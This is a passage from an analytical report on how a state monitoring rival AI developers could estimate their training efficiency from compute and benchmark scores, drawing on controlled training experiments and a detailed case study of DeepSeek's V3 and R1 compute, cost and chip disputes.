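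This problem affects the formula with k and b less. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a recipe, so differences between developers could not distort it, and they gave every model its own b. The state would lose that protection if it estimated k from successive generations of the host's models. A developer is more likely to commit a huge run to a recipe that has already done well in small tests, so the largest runs would tend to have the best recipes and k would come out too high. Whitfill's objection still applies to the figure the state subtracts for the field's progress, because that figure depends on which developers were at the frontier on each date.

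One remedy Whitfill suggests is to find something that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods. American export controls probably don't meet that condition. They limit Chinese developers' chips for reasons unrelated to any one company's skill, but a company that is short of chips has more reason to work on efficiency. His other suggestion is to run experiments in which the researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

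## What controlled training experiments show

In a controlled experiment of the kind Whitfill suggests, researchers train a series of models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute, then repeat the series with one element of the recipe changed. Comparing the two series shows how much compute the change saves.

A monitoring state could run such experiments at home. The first series of models would give it a reference curve from runs whose compute it knows exactly. Further series could test explanations of a rival's score. If analysts suspected that the rival owed its efficiency to a published technique, engineers could train models with and without that technique and see whether it saved enough compute to explain the score.

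### The Transformer and its predecessor

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained models with old and new methods to try to account for the field's past gains. The 2024 language-model study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Their oldest design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Language models commonly used it before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the basis of today's large models. A Transformer processes each token using all the earlier tokens directly.

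The researchers trained both designs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM, on the same web text. For each design they searched for the best learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They then measured each model's loss, its error in predicting text it had not seen, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could avoid. The rest fell smoothly as compute grew:

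L − 1.9 = A × F^(−a)

L is the loss, F is the training compute and A is a constant. The exponent a, which measures how fast the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, the paper's first version put the advantage at 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 times at two fixed levels of loss. By the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

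Later refinements to the Transformer behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them, including how the model encodes each word's position, and got an exponent of 0.089, so the gain from the refinements hardly changed with scale. Together, the four made training only 1.33 times as efficient, though their separate effects suggested 3.55 times. The efficiency formula treats the parts of a recipe as factors that multiply inside R. A state that multiplied published gains in this way would therefore tend to overestimate how much of a rival's ratio they explain.

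The other change whose benefit grew with scale was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and training text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this switch using published formulas, without training any models. The gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³.

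The total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the new sizing rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which attributes 88 percent of the gain to the first two.

Epoch AI objects that this result depends on extrapolating far beyond the training runs. The runs in the paper's first version used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, but the researchers extended the curves to 10²³. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10²², still more than four orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. Curves that diverge at small scale may not keep diverging at the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger.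 The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes still accounted for most of it. The researchers also concede that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

The experiments leave out two other sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, and they judged published estimates of the gains from data, which run up to threefold, too uncertain to include in the total. They also did not study post-training. Their paper is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but it doesn't show how much of a current developer's efficiency comes from architecture.

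### A ratio holds at the scale where it was measured

A forecast that assumes a constant ratio as runs get larger can be badly wrong. Suppose that R is 3 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the host's advantage grew as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, R would be about 7 at 10²⁵ and 18 at 10²⁶. A forecast that kept R at 3 would then underestimate the host's effective compute sixfold at 10²⁶. If the advantage came from refinements like the four that Gundlach and colleagues reversed, R would reach only about 3.7. The state would therefore have to know which kind of advantage the host had before it could forecast R for larger runs.

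Researchers disagree about which techniques belong in which group. For example, Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts, a design that splits the model into many sub-networks and activates only a few for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These two figures are hard to reconcile, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute.

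Other gains may shrink as compute grows. Forethought also cites a paper in which filtering low-quality text out of the training data helped at small scale but hurt once there was enough compute. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale. It probably works better at scale, because a model too weak to solve any of the practice problems gives the training process no successes to reinforce.

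The choice of reference developer matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a host trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without improving its recipe, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary Transformer. A state that kept an outdated reference curve for continuity could therefore report steady progress by a rival whose recipe had not improved.

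The measured rate of progress also depends on how much compute the field uses. Forethought cites the first version of the MIT paper for a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 among developers who kept pace with the growth in compute. The gain was 155-fold for a developer whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### Larger experiments

More recent work is closer in scale to real models. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) describes 64 training runs that Allen-Zhu conducted at Meta, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens of text. An 8-billion-parameter run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP and cost roughly $100,000, so a government could afford hundreds of them. However, leading models use thousands of times as much compute.

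One set of experiments tested a small addition to the Transformer called Canon layers. These layers give each token a weighted mix of its own internal values and those of the three tokens before it, and add less than 0.2 percent to the model's parameters. The modified model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28 percent fewer training tokens at 8 billion parameters, 32 percent fewer at 3 billion and 25 percent fewer at 1.3 billion.

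In his earlier tests, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was smaller than the random variation between runs. He can't say whether the longer training or the better text made it detectable. A monitoring state that tried a rival's published technique in a small test could also miss the gain and dismiss the correct explanation for the rival's efficiency.

Weak comparisons cause the opposite error. Allen-Zhu cites claims that new optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into parameter changes, save 29 to 50 percent of training. When other researchers tuned the standard optimizer properly, the saving fell to at most 9 percent. Small mistakes can also distort a well-designed test. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing a component from a model strongly changed how much the model benefited from a certain kind of data. The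 models with and without the component shared 140 blocks of parameters, but 53 of these had started with different random values. When the researchers corrected this, the effect disappeared.

### Data and distillation

Allen-Zhu's modified 8-billion-parameter model matched Meta's Llama 3.1-8B with about a fifteenth of its training tokens. Canon layers explain little of that difference, since their 28 percent saving is a factor of 1.4, which leaves a nearly elevenfold difference unexplained. Much of the rest probably comes from the training text, which Nvidia had filtered and partly rewritten with language models. Meta may also have trained its small model on more text than was efficient, as developers often do to get a model that is cheap to run.

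Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, gives a more direct comparison. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination of the two. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The measured gain from changing both was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total, giving 44-fold.

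The paper warns that better text may matter less for large models, which can absorb lower-quality material without losing much. It also scores its models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and a coding test might have favoured different data. Still, the result fits an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, taken up in the forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

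*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an experiment with a larger model, which has 80 billion parameters. Its developers replaced the data, then the architecture, then the training settings of an existing recipe, keeping each change as they made the next. They report that the new data improved all 13 of their measures, while the new settings helped mainly with mathematics. Because the gains overlap, the measured gain from each step might have been different in another order.

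Cost comparisons can overstate the gains from better data and algorithms. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy spent $73 training nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI's 2019 training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively splits this 600-fold difference into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that runs the chips faster, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so on this guess nanochat's efficiency ratio against GPT-2 is about 40.

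Some of the best training data comes from other models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, which are usually cleaner than ordinary web text. These outputs can also contain more information, because they can include the larger model's estimated probability for every possible next word.

DistilBERT nearly matched BERT with 3% of its training compute, an efficiency gain of about 33 times. That gain disappears if the state also counts the compute used to train BERT, the teacher model, because the total for teacher and student is then 1.03 times BERT's. A host that made ten such students from one teacher would use 1.3 times BERT's compute in all, or 0.13 times per student, for a gain of about 8 times. The state's telemetry might include the teacher's training run if the host trained the teacher itself, but it would show only the student's run if the teacher belonged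 to a foreign company.

Developers can also generate useful data without a stronger model. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained briefly on abstract sequences generated by simple programs before training on real text. These models matched ordinary ones while using 66 percent as much web text or 75 percent as much code. The experiments went up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the saving at the scale of leading models is unknown.

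### From the ratio to the recipe

Could a state work backwards from an efficiency ratio to the techniques behind it? The published gains allow a simple test. Suppose that a host trains a model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and that the reference developer would need about ten times as much to match it. The run is small by current standards, but researchers measured most of the gains below near that scale. The reference developer trains ordinary Transformers on average web text and sizes them by the 2020 rule. At least two sets of public techniques could explain the ratio:

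| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Mixture of experts (7-fold) and Canon layers (1.4-fold) | Chinchilla sizing rule (3.7-fold) and better text (3-fold) |
| Combined gain, if the factors multiply | 9.8-fold | 11-fold |
| Parameters active for each token | About 9 billion | About 2 billion |
| Training text | About 23 billion tokens | About 100 billion tokens |

Even with perfect telemetry, ordinary errors in benchmark scores leave R uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, so the state could not tell an R of 9.8 from one of 11. The factors would probably overlap in practice, which would lower both totals, but the state still could not tell which recipe the host had used.

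Open weights would settle the question quickly, because the downloaded file would show whether the model had separate experts and how many parameters it activated for each token. Dividing the telemetry figure by six times the number of activated parameters would give the amount of training text, which would show which sizing rule the host had followed. Comparing architectures is also fairly easy. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the reference code in a widely used public library and found that 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025 took at least two of their three main building blocks from another model, though this partly reflects how the library's maintainers write code. The weights would not contain the training text, however, so the state could conclude that the host had better data only by ruling out other explanations.

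Technical papers give limited help in estimating training efficiency. In a random sample of 40 reports on open models, Türkoğlu found that 29 gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the compute and only 2 described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. The reports made 73 claims about new techniques in architecture or training, and 19 of the claims came with a controlled comparison. Two language models classified the reports, and no human has checked their work. The models agreed poorly on whether the data mixture could be rebuilt. If the counts are roughly right, a state reading a rival's paper would usually learn which techniques the developer credits but not how much each one saved.

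A record of when the host trained could narrow the options further. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of gains. If that is true, a state watching OpenAI's data centers would have seen better models appear without a new pretraining run for any of them, which would point away from both recipes in the table. Sensors can't yet reliably distinguish pretraining from post-training, but it might be easier to establish that no months-long pretraining run took place. A large inference job before training could mean that the host was generating synthetic data, though it could also just be serving customers.

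If the host kept its weights private, the state could look for weaknesses typical of a particular design. Allen-Zhu tested several alternatives to the Transformer that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. They matched or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks but were worse at recalling a birth year stated before about 500 tokens of unrelated text. They answered correctly 72 to 98 percent of the time, compared with at least 99.5 percent for the Transformers, a difference that a single capability score would not show.

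If the host released models of several sizes, the state's engineers could also train both recipes at those sizes and see which one reproduced the trend in R. Recipe A's advantage should grow with compute, because the gain from mixture of experts does. With recipe B, the gain from the sizing rule would grow, but the gain from filtered text might shrink.

Matching the host's results would show only that a recipe could have produced them. Allen-Zhu compared two of his alternative designs, one with a more elaborate rule for updating its memory. With Canon layers added, their average benchmark scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, and their loss curves were almost identical throughout training.

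## The DeepSeek case

On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek, a company based in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released a language model called DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had begun in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. The model's technical report disclosed how many chips the company had used for training and for how long. V3 scored close to the leading American models, and its training run looked remarkably cheap, so analysts tried to estimate how efficient its developers were. They faced the same problem as a monitoring state, but they had no telemetry, and nobody outside DeepSeek had checked the compute figure.

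### The published figures

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes the H800 as an H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. The later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek priced a chip-hour at $2, which gave a cost of $5.576 million.

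DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure covered only V3's official training. The figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters. Many people who later attacked or celebrated the figure treated it as the full cost of developing V3, which DeepSeek had never claimed.

Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before V3. That is eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 took. Willison concluded in *DeepSeek v3*, a blog post from the time of V3's release, that it was now possible to train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. He also quoted Karpathy, who said that V3 looked stronger than Meta's model and that this level of ability was supposed to need a cluster of about 16,000 chips.

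### From chip-hours to FLOP

DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone can check part of the calculation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* confirms the total by multiplying out the dimensions in the model's configuration file, which gives 653 billion parameters for the experts alone. The number of training tokens can't be checked in the same way. Taking DeepSeek's figure, the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives

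6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the 10²⁵ that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for the size and cost of training runs to a model with V3's design. It predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true, because a company could pass the same test by inventing a plausible token count and deriving the chip-hours from it.

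The estimate is much less accurate if it starts from chip-hours alone. Epoch AI assumes that each H800 could perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for part of the training. At that speed, the pretraining run would have completed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the token count implies that utilization was only about 23 percent. A forum comment in *Artemium's Shortform* assumed 40 percent, with a similar peak speed and the full 2.8 million chip-hours, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 70 percent more than the token count implies.

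A monitoring state could easily have made the same mistake. If it had assumed the 30 to 50 percent utilization typical of large runs, it would have estimated V3's compute at between 4.3 × 10²⁴ and 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with a perfect record of the chips and hours, it would have underestimated DeepSeek's efficiency by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

Utilization was low largely because the experts were spread across many chips. In each of 58 layers, the chips had to send a vector of 7,168 numbers for every token to eight experts, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI calculates that this came to about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run. If all of it had gone over the slower network links, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, the transfer would have taken more than 11 days. That covers only sending tokens to the experts while the model makes its predictions. Collecting the results, and repeating both steps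 to adjust the parameters, could have taken longer than the entire run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by sending data while the chips were computing and by making experts on nearby chips more likely to work on the same tokens.

The time lost to this communication roughly cancelled the time saved by using shorter numbers. V3's run completed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, almost the same as Meta's run for Llama 3.1-405B. The popular comparison of chip-hours, which gives a factor of 11, is therefore close to the comparison of FLOP, which gives about 12. The two factors could have differed widely if either company had used its chips more or less efficiently.

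### Breakthrough or expected progress?

To turn the compute figure into an efficiency ratio, an analyst also needs V3's score and a model to compare it with. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1-405B and about the same as two closed American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists scores for those three models on Epoch's capabilities index, with 128 points each for Llama and GPT-4o and 130 for Claude. A two-point difference on that index corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute.

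If V3 was exactly as good as Llama 3.1-405B, the score term drops out of the formula and the efficiency ratio is 3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 3.3 × 10²⁴, or about 12. If V3 was as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ratio against Meta rises to between 17 and 19. This comparison supports the view that V3 was a breakthrough. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses it as evidence that better algorithms could keep improving models even if the supply of compute stopped growing. Interconnects calls V3 extremely good for the FLOP used, probably even compared with some closed models.

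In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He put V3 behind Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, an estimate he considered generous to DeepSeek. Together, the two factors meant that a model like V3 could cost eight times less than Sonnet and still be on trend.

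Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, but he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". If "a few" tens of millions of dollars means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3, which is less than the eightfold difference expected from the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the difference would be ninefold and V3 would be slightly ahead of the trend.

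Two of his numbers are guesses, and he had an interest in the outcome because DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier. The fourfold rate also appears to include gains from better hardware, so it measures savings in dollars rather than FLOP. But a different rate would not make V3 look much more efficient. At threefold a year, the expected saving after his discount is 4.6 to 6 times, about what V3 achieved. At tenfold a year, it is 11 to 20 times, well above what V3 achieved.

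Comparing V3 with the older GPT-4, using the method of the worked example, gives a similar answer. If GPT-4o's score of 1.77 is right for V3, OpenAI would have needed about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it with GPT-4's recipe, 18 times what DeepSeek used. In the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the field's efficiency should have grown about 22-fold. GPT-4o can't serve as the reference because Epoch AI inferred its training compute from its scores. In the table of all three comparisons, the first two rows use the sixfold yearly gain from Ho and colleagues, and the third uses costs, with Sonnet at $30 million and Amodei's other assumptions.

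| Reference model | Assumed ability of V3 | V3's efficiency ratio | Expected of a contemporary | V3 relative to contemporaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Equal to Llama 3.1-405B | 12 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | Equal to GPT-4o | 18 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Worse than Sonnet by a factor of two in compute | 2.7 | 3 to 4 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

DeepSeek looks five times as efficient as its peers in the first row and slightly less efficient in the other two, although its compute is the same in all three. The GPT-4 row is the least certain, because the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute alone could put the final figure anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. The Llama row has the best-documented compute, but Meta was unusually easy to beat because Llama 3.1-405B is an ordinary Transformer that uses every parameter for every token.

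Epoch AI makes the same point with a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute and scored much lower. It attributes the difference to architectural features that Meta's model lacked and possibly to better data. Mixture of experts might explain most of the gap. Published estimates of its advantage over an ordinary Transformer run from twofold to 20-fold, though the comment in *Artemium's Shortform* calls the highest hard to believe. Other improvements would have to supply a further factor of 1.7 if the gain were sevenfold, or 6 if it were twofold.

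Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about six months in software efficiency. Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, took a position between the two camps. They were not surprised that V3 beat GPT-4o with less compute, because GPT-4o was seven months old and efficiency was improving quickly everywhere. But they credited DeepSeek with innovations that the leading American companies had not yet achieved, and expected those companies to copy them almost immediately.

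The evidence suggests that V3's developers were close to the most efficient in the world and well ahead of Meta. The claim that they had overtaken every American company rests on a comparison with Meta, which was not the most efficient of those companies. Amodei acknowledged that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected fall in cost.

### How many chips, and how much money?

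The largest public argument was about DeepSeek's total resources. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. They were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to operate.

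These are one firm's estimates. Amodei repeats the 50,000 figure but says that no one can be certain of it. Sources also disagree about which chips it counts. Interconnects attributes to Patel an estimate of 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips, while Patel's own article gives 50,000 Hopper chips. An H100 can perform about three times as many operations a second as an A100, so the first version implies much less computing power. Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, but later corrected himself because the total included three kinds of chip.

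Even the lower estimates leave room for much more than one training run. On 20,000 Hopper chips, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would take less than six days. According to Interconnects, whose author trains open models at the American research institute Ai2, the pretraining experiments for V3 probably used two to four times the compute in DeepSeek's report. At $2 per chip-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. Interconnects also estimates that a year of operations cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million. The V3 paper alone lists 139 technical authors.

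None of this contradicts DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for the final run. A developer's yearly budget also covers failed ideas, staff and idle chips, as it did at the American companies. Amodei accepted the figure and objected only to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total.

A state should use a rival's total compute to estimate how many chips the rival needs to stay competitive, and the final run's compute to calculate the efficiency ratio. If the state's sensors had also counted V3's experiments, then by the Interconnects estimate it would have recorded three to five times the final run's compute, and the ratio of 12 against Llama would have fallen to between 2.3 and 3.9.

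### Whether DeepSeek had banned or undeclared chips

The SemiAnalysis estimate included H100s, which the United States had barred from sale to China since the chip came out. Amodei therefore reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. He added that the H800s had probably shipped legally before October 2023, when Washington banned them too. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

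Some sceptics went further and suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 on far more compute than it reported. DeepSeek did have a motive to understate the figure, because a Chinese developer under chip controls has every reason to claim that it can do more with less, as Interconnects observes. But if DeepSeek had wanted to hide its compute, it could have left the figure out of the paper, as many developers do, without risking exposure later.

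DeepSeek could have hidden a large training run in the fleet that Patel and colleagues describe. Matching Llama 3.1-405B with Meta's recipe would have taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rate per chip-hour that DeepSeek and Meta both achieved, 20,000 Hopper chips could have done that much computation in about 64 days.

V3's published weights make this story very unlikely. They show only 37 billion active parameters, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would correspond to about 171 trillion tokens, more than eleven times the amount either company reported using. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported. It thought the published chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design and that 14.8 trillion tokens was in line with other models of its size.

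A smaller deception would have been much harder to catch because, as Amodei notes, outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens and reported half that, the weights would look no different, and every efficiency ratio in the table would be double its true value.

### R1 and the figure that came later

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it built by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 beat R1 on six of the eleven benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' results. DeepSeek did not say how much compute the extra training took. Patel and colleagues called the omission deliberate and argued that the true figure would show the company had more chips than its account suggested.

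Epoch AI tried to reconstruct the figure from details in the paper. In each step of the reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each of a batch of questions. Epoch AI inferred from the paper's charts that there were about 8,000 steps and that the average answer was about 4,000 tokens long. It took the other two numbers, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, from DeepSeek's earlier work. That gives about 2.1 trillion tokens. V3's attention mechanism needs extra arithmetic on long texts, so Epoch AI allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6 and arrived at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, worth about $1 million.

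DeepSeek also ran a second round of reinforcement learning, about which it published less. Epoch AI kept its estimate for all of R1's extra training at $1 million because the batch size might have been half what it had assumed. It thought the estimate could as easily be too high as too low.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek reported in the supplementary material that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, and that it had used mainly H800s. If DeepSeek used the same price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on the V3 cluster.

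Epoch AI's estimate was therefore more than three times too high, even though the paper was more detailed than most. The error mattered little for the model as a whole, since Epoch AI's figure would add 19 percent to V3's compute and DeepSeek's about 5 percent. A similar error could matter much more for later reasoning models. Amodei described developers in early 2025 as spending very little on reinforcement learning but working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

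The $294,000 figure weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek had kept quiet to conceal a large fleet of chips, but doesn't rule it out, because DeepSeek supplied this figure too. Peer reviewers can ask whether a method would work as described, but they don't audit a company's chip-hours.

The price a company chooses to charge for running a model gives very little information about how much compute trained it, but some readers inferred R1's efficiency from its price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large profit margin. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers. They also pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, which received almost no attention.

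Later DeepSeek models don't suggest that the company has pulled ahead of its American competitors. V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 15 percent more than V3. CAISI judged V4 Pro, from April 2026, to be about eight months behind the American frontier. That lag is no shorter than the six months Epoch AI estimated for V3 or the 7 to 10 months in Amodei's essay, though the three estimates used different methods. The lag alone doesn't show how efficiently DeepSeek trained V4, because a model can trail if its developer had less compute or used its compute less well. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing V4's training compute.

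### The distillation dispute

In January 2025, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors from using its outputs this way. If DeepSeek did this, it may have reached its scores partly through compute that OpenAI had paid for. Amodei, whose essay was otherwise sceptical of DeepSeek's reputation, took no position on distillation from Western models.

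According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3, like most language models, had been trained on text from the web, including any AI-generated text already there.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but he found the denial plausible because other laboratories had reproduced the approach and got very high performance from reinforcement learning alone.

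That evidence is fairly strong for R1's reasoning but weaker for V3, whose scores the efficiency table uses. DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Interconnects explains why the question is hard to settle from outside. The web now contains so much ChatGPT output that traces of it in a model don't prove anyone collected it on purpose, and a developer may have little desire to filter it out if it improves the model.

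According to Interconnects, DeepSeek also used a teacher model of its own, the earlier reasoning model R1-Lite, to generate synthetic data for V3. The reported chip-hours cover only V3's official training, so they leave out the compute used to make R1-Lite. That amount might be small, but it should be included in any comparison with a developer that trained without a teacher model.

### The reaction in markets and in Washington

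The $5.576 million figure drew limited public attention for a month. Then R1 came out, DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's rise had unsettled American markets.

Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* traces the panic to a comparison between numbers that weren't comparable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Amodei had put the cost of current models at about $100 million. DeepSeek's figure was about 5 percent of that, but neither man had explained what his number included. The known compute figures also suggest a narrower gap. GPT-4 took about 6 times as much compute as V3 and, on Altman's figure, at least 18 times as much money. The remaining factor of three must come from older chips,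 higher prices or a broader definition of cost, none of which would mean that V3's developers used FLOP more efficiently.

Amodei argued that cheaper training raises demand for chips. When a new method halves the cost of reaching a given ability, he said, companies keep their budgets and train a better model, because it is worth more. He found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. Investors who sold them seem to have assumed that cheaper training meant lower demand for chips. Patel and colleagues reported at the end of January that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

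Both sides of the argument over export controls also used the same figure. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were finding ways to do more with limited computing resources. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely stop progress in the countries they target. Yet it also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips, which suggests that the controls had some effect.

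Amodei drew the opposite lesson. He thought DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies, so its success with one mid-sized run did not show that chips were unimportant. The controls were meant to prevent China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most capable systems to need in 2026 and 2027, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. He thought smuggling millions of chips would be difficult to hide.

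What DeepSeek did only partly supports the claim that scarcity made it efficient. Its special communication software made up for the H800's slow links, so it probably does owe something to the export rules. Training with 8-bit numbers also helped the company get more from each chip. But both techniques let a chip complete more operations per hour without changing the number of operations in the run, so neither improves an efficiency ratio measured in FLOP. The techniques that could account for that ratio, such as mixture of experts and better data, would have been just as useful to a developer with unlimited chips. Amodei also thought that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

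### Which disputes telemetry would have settled

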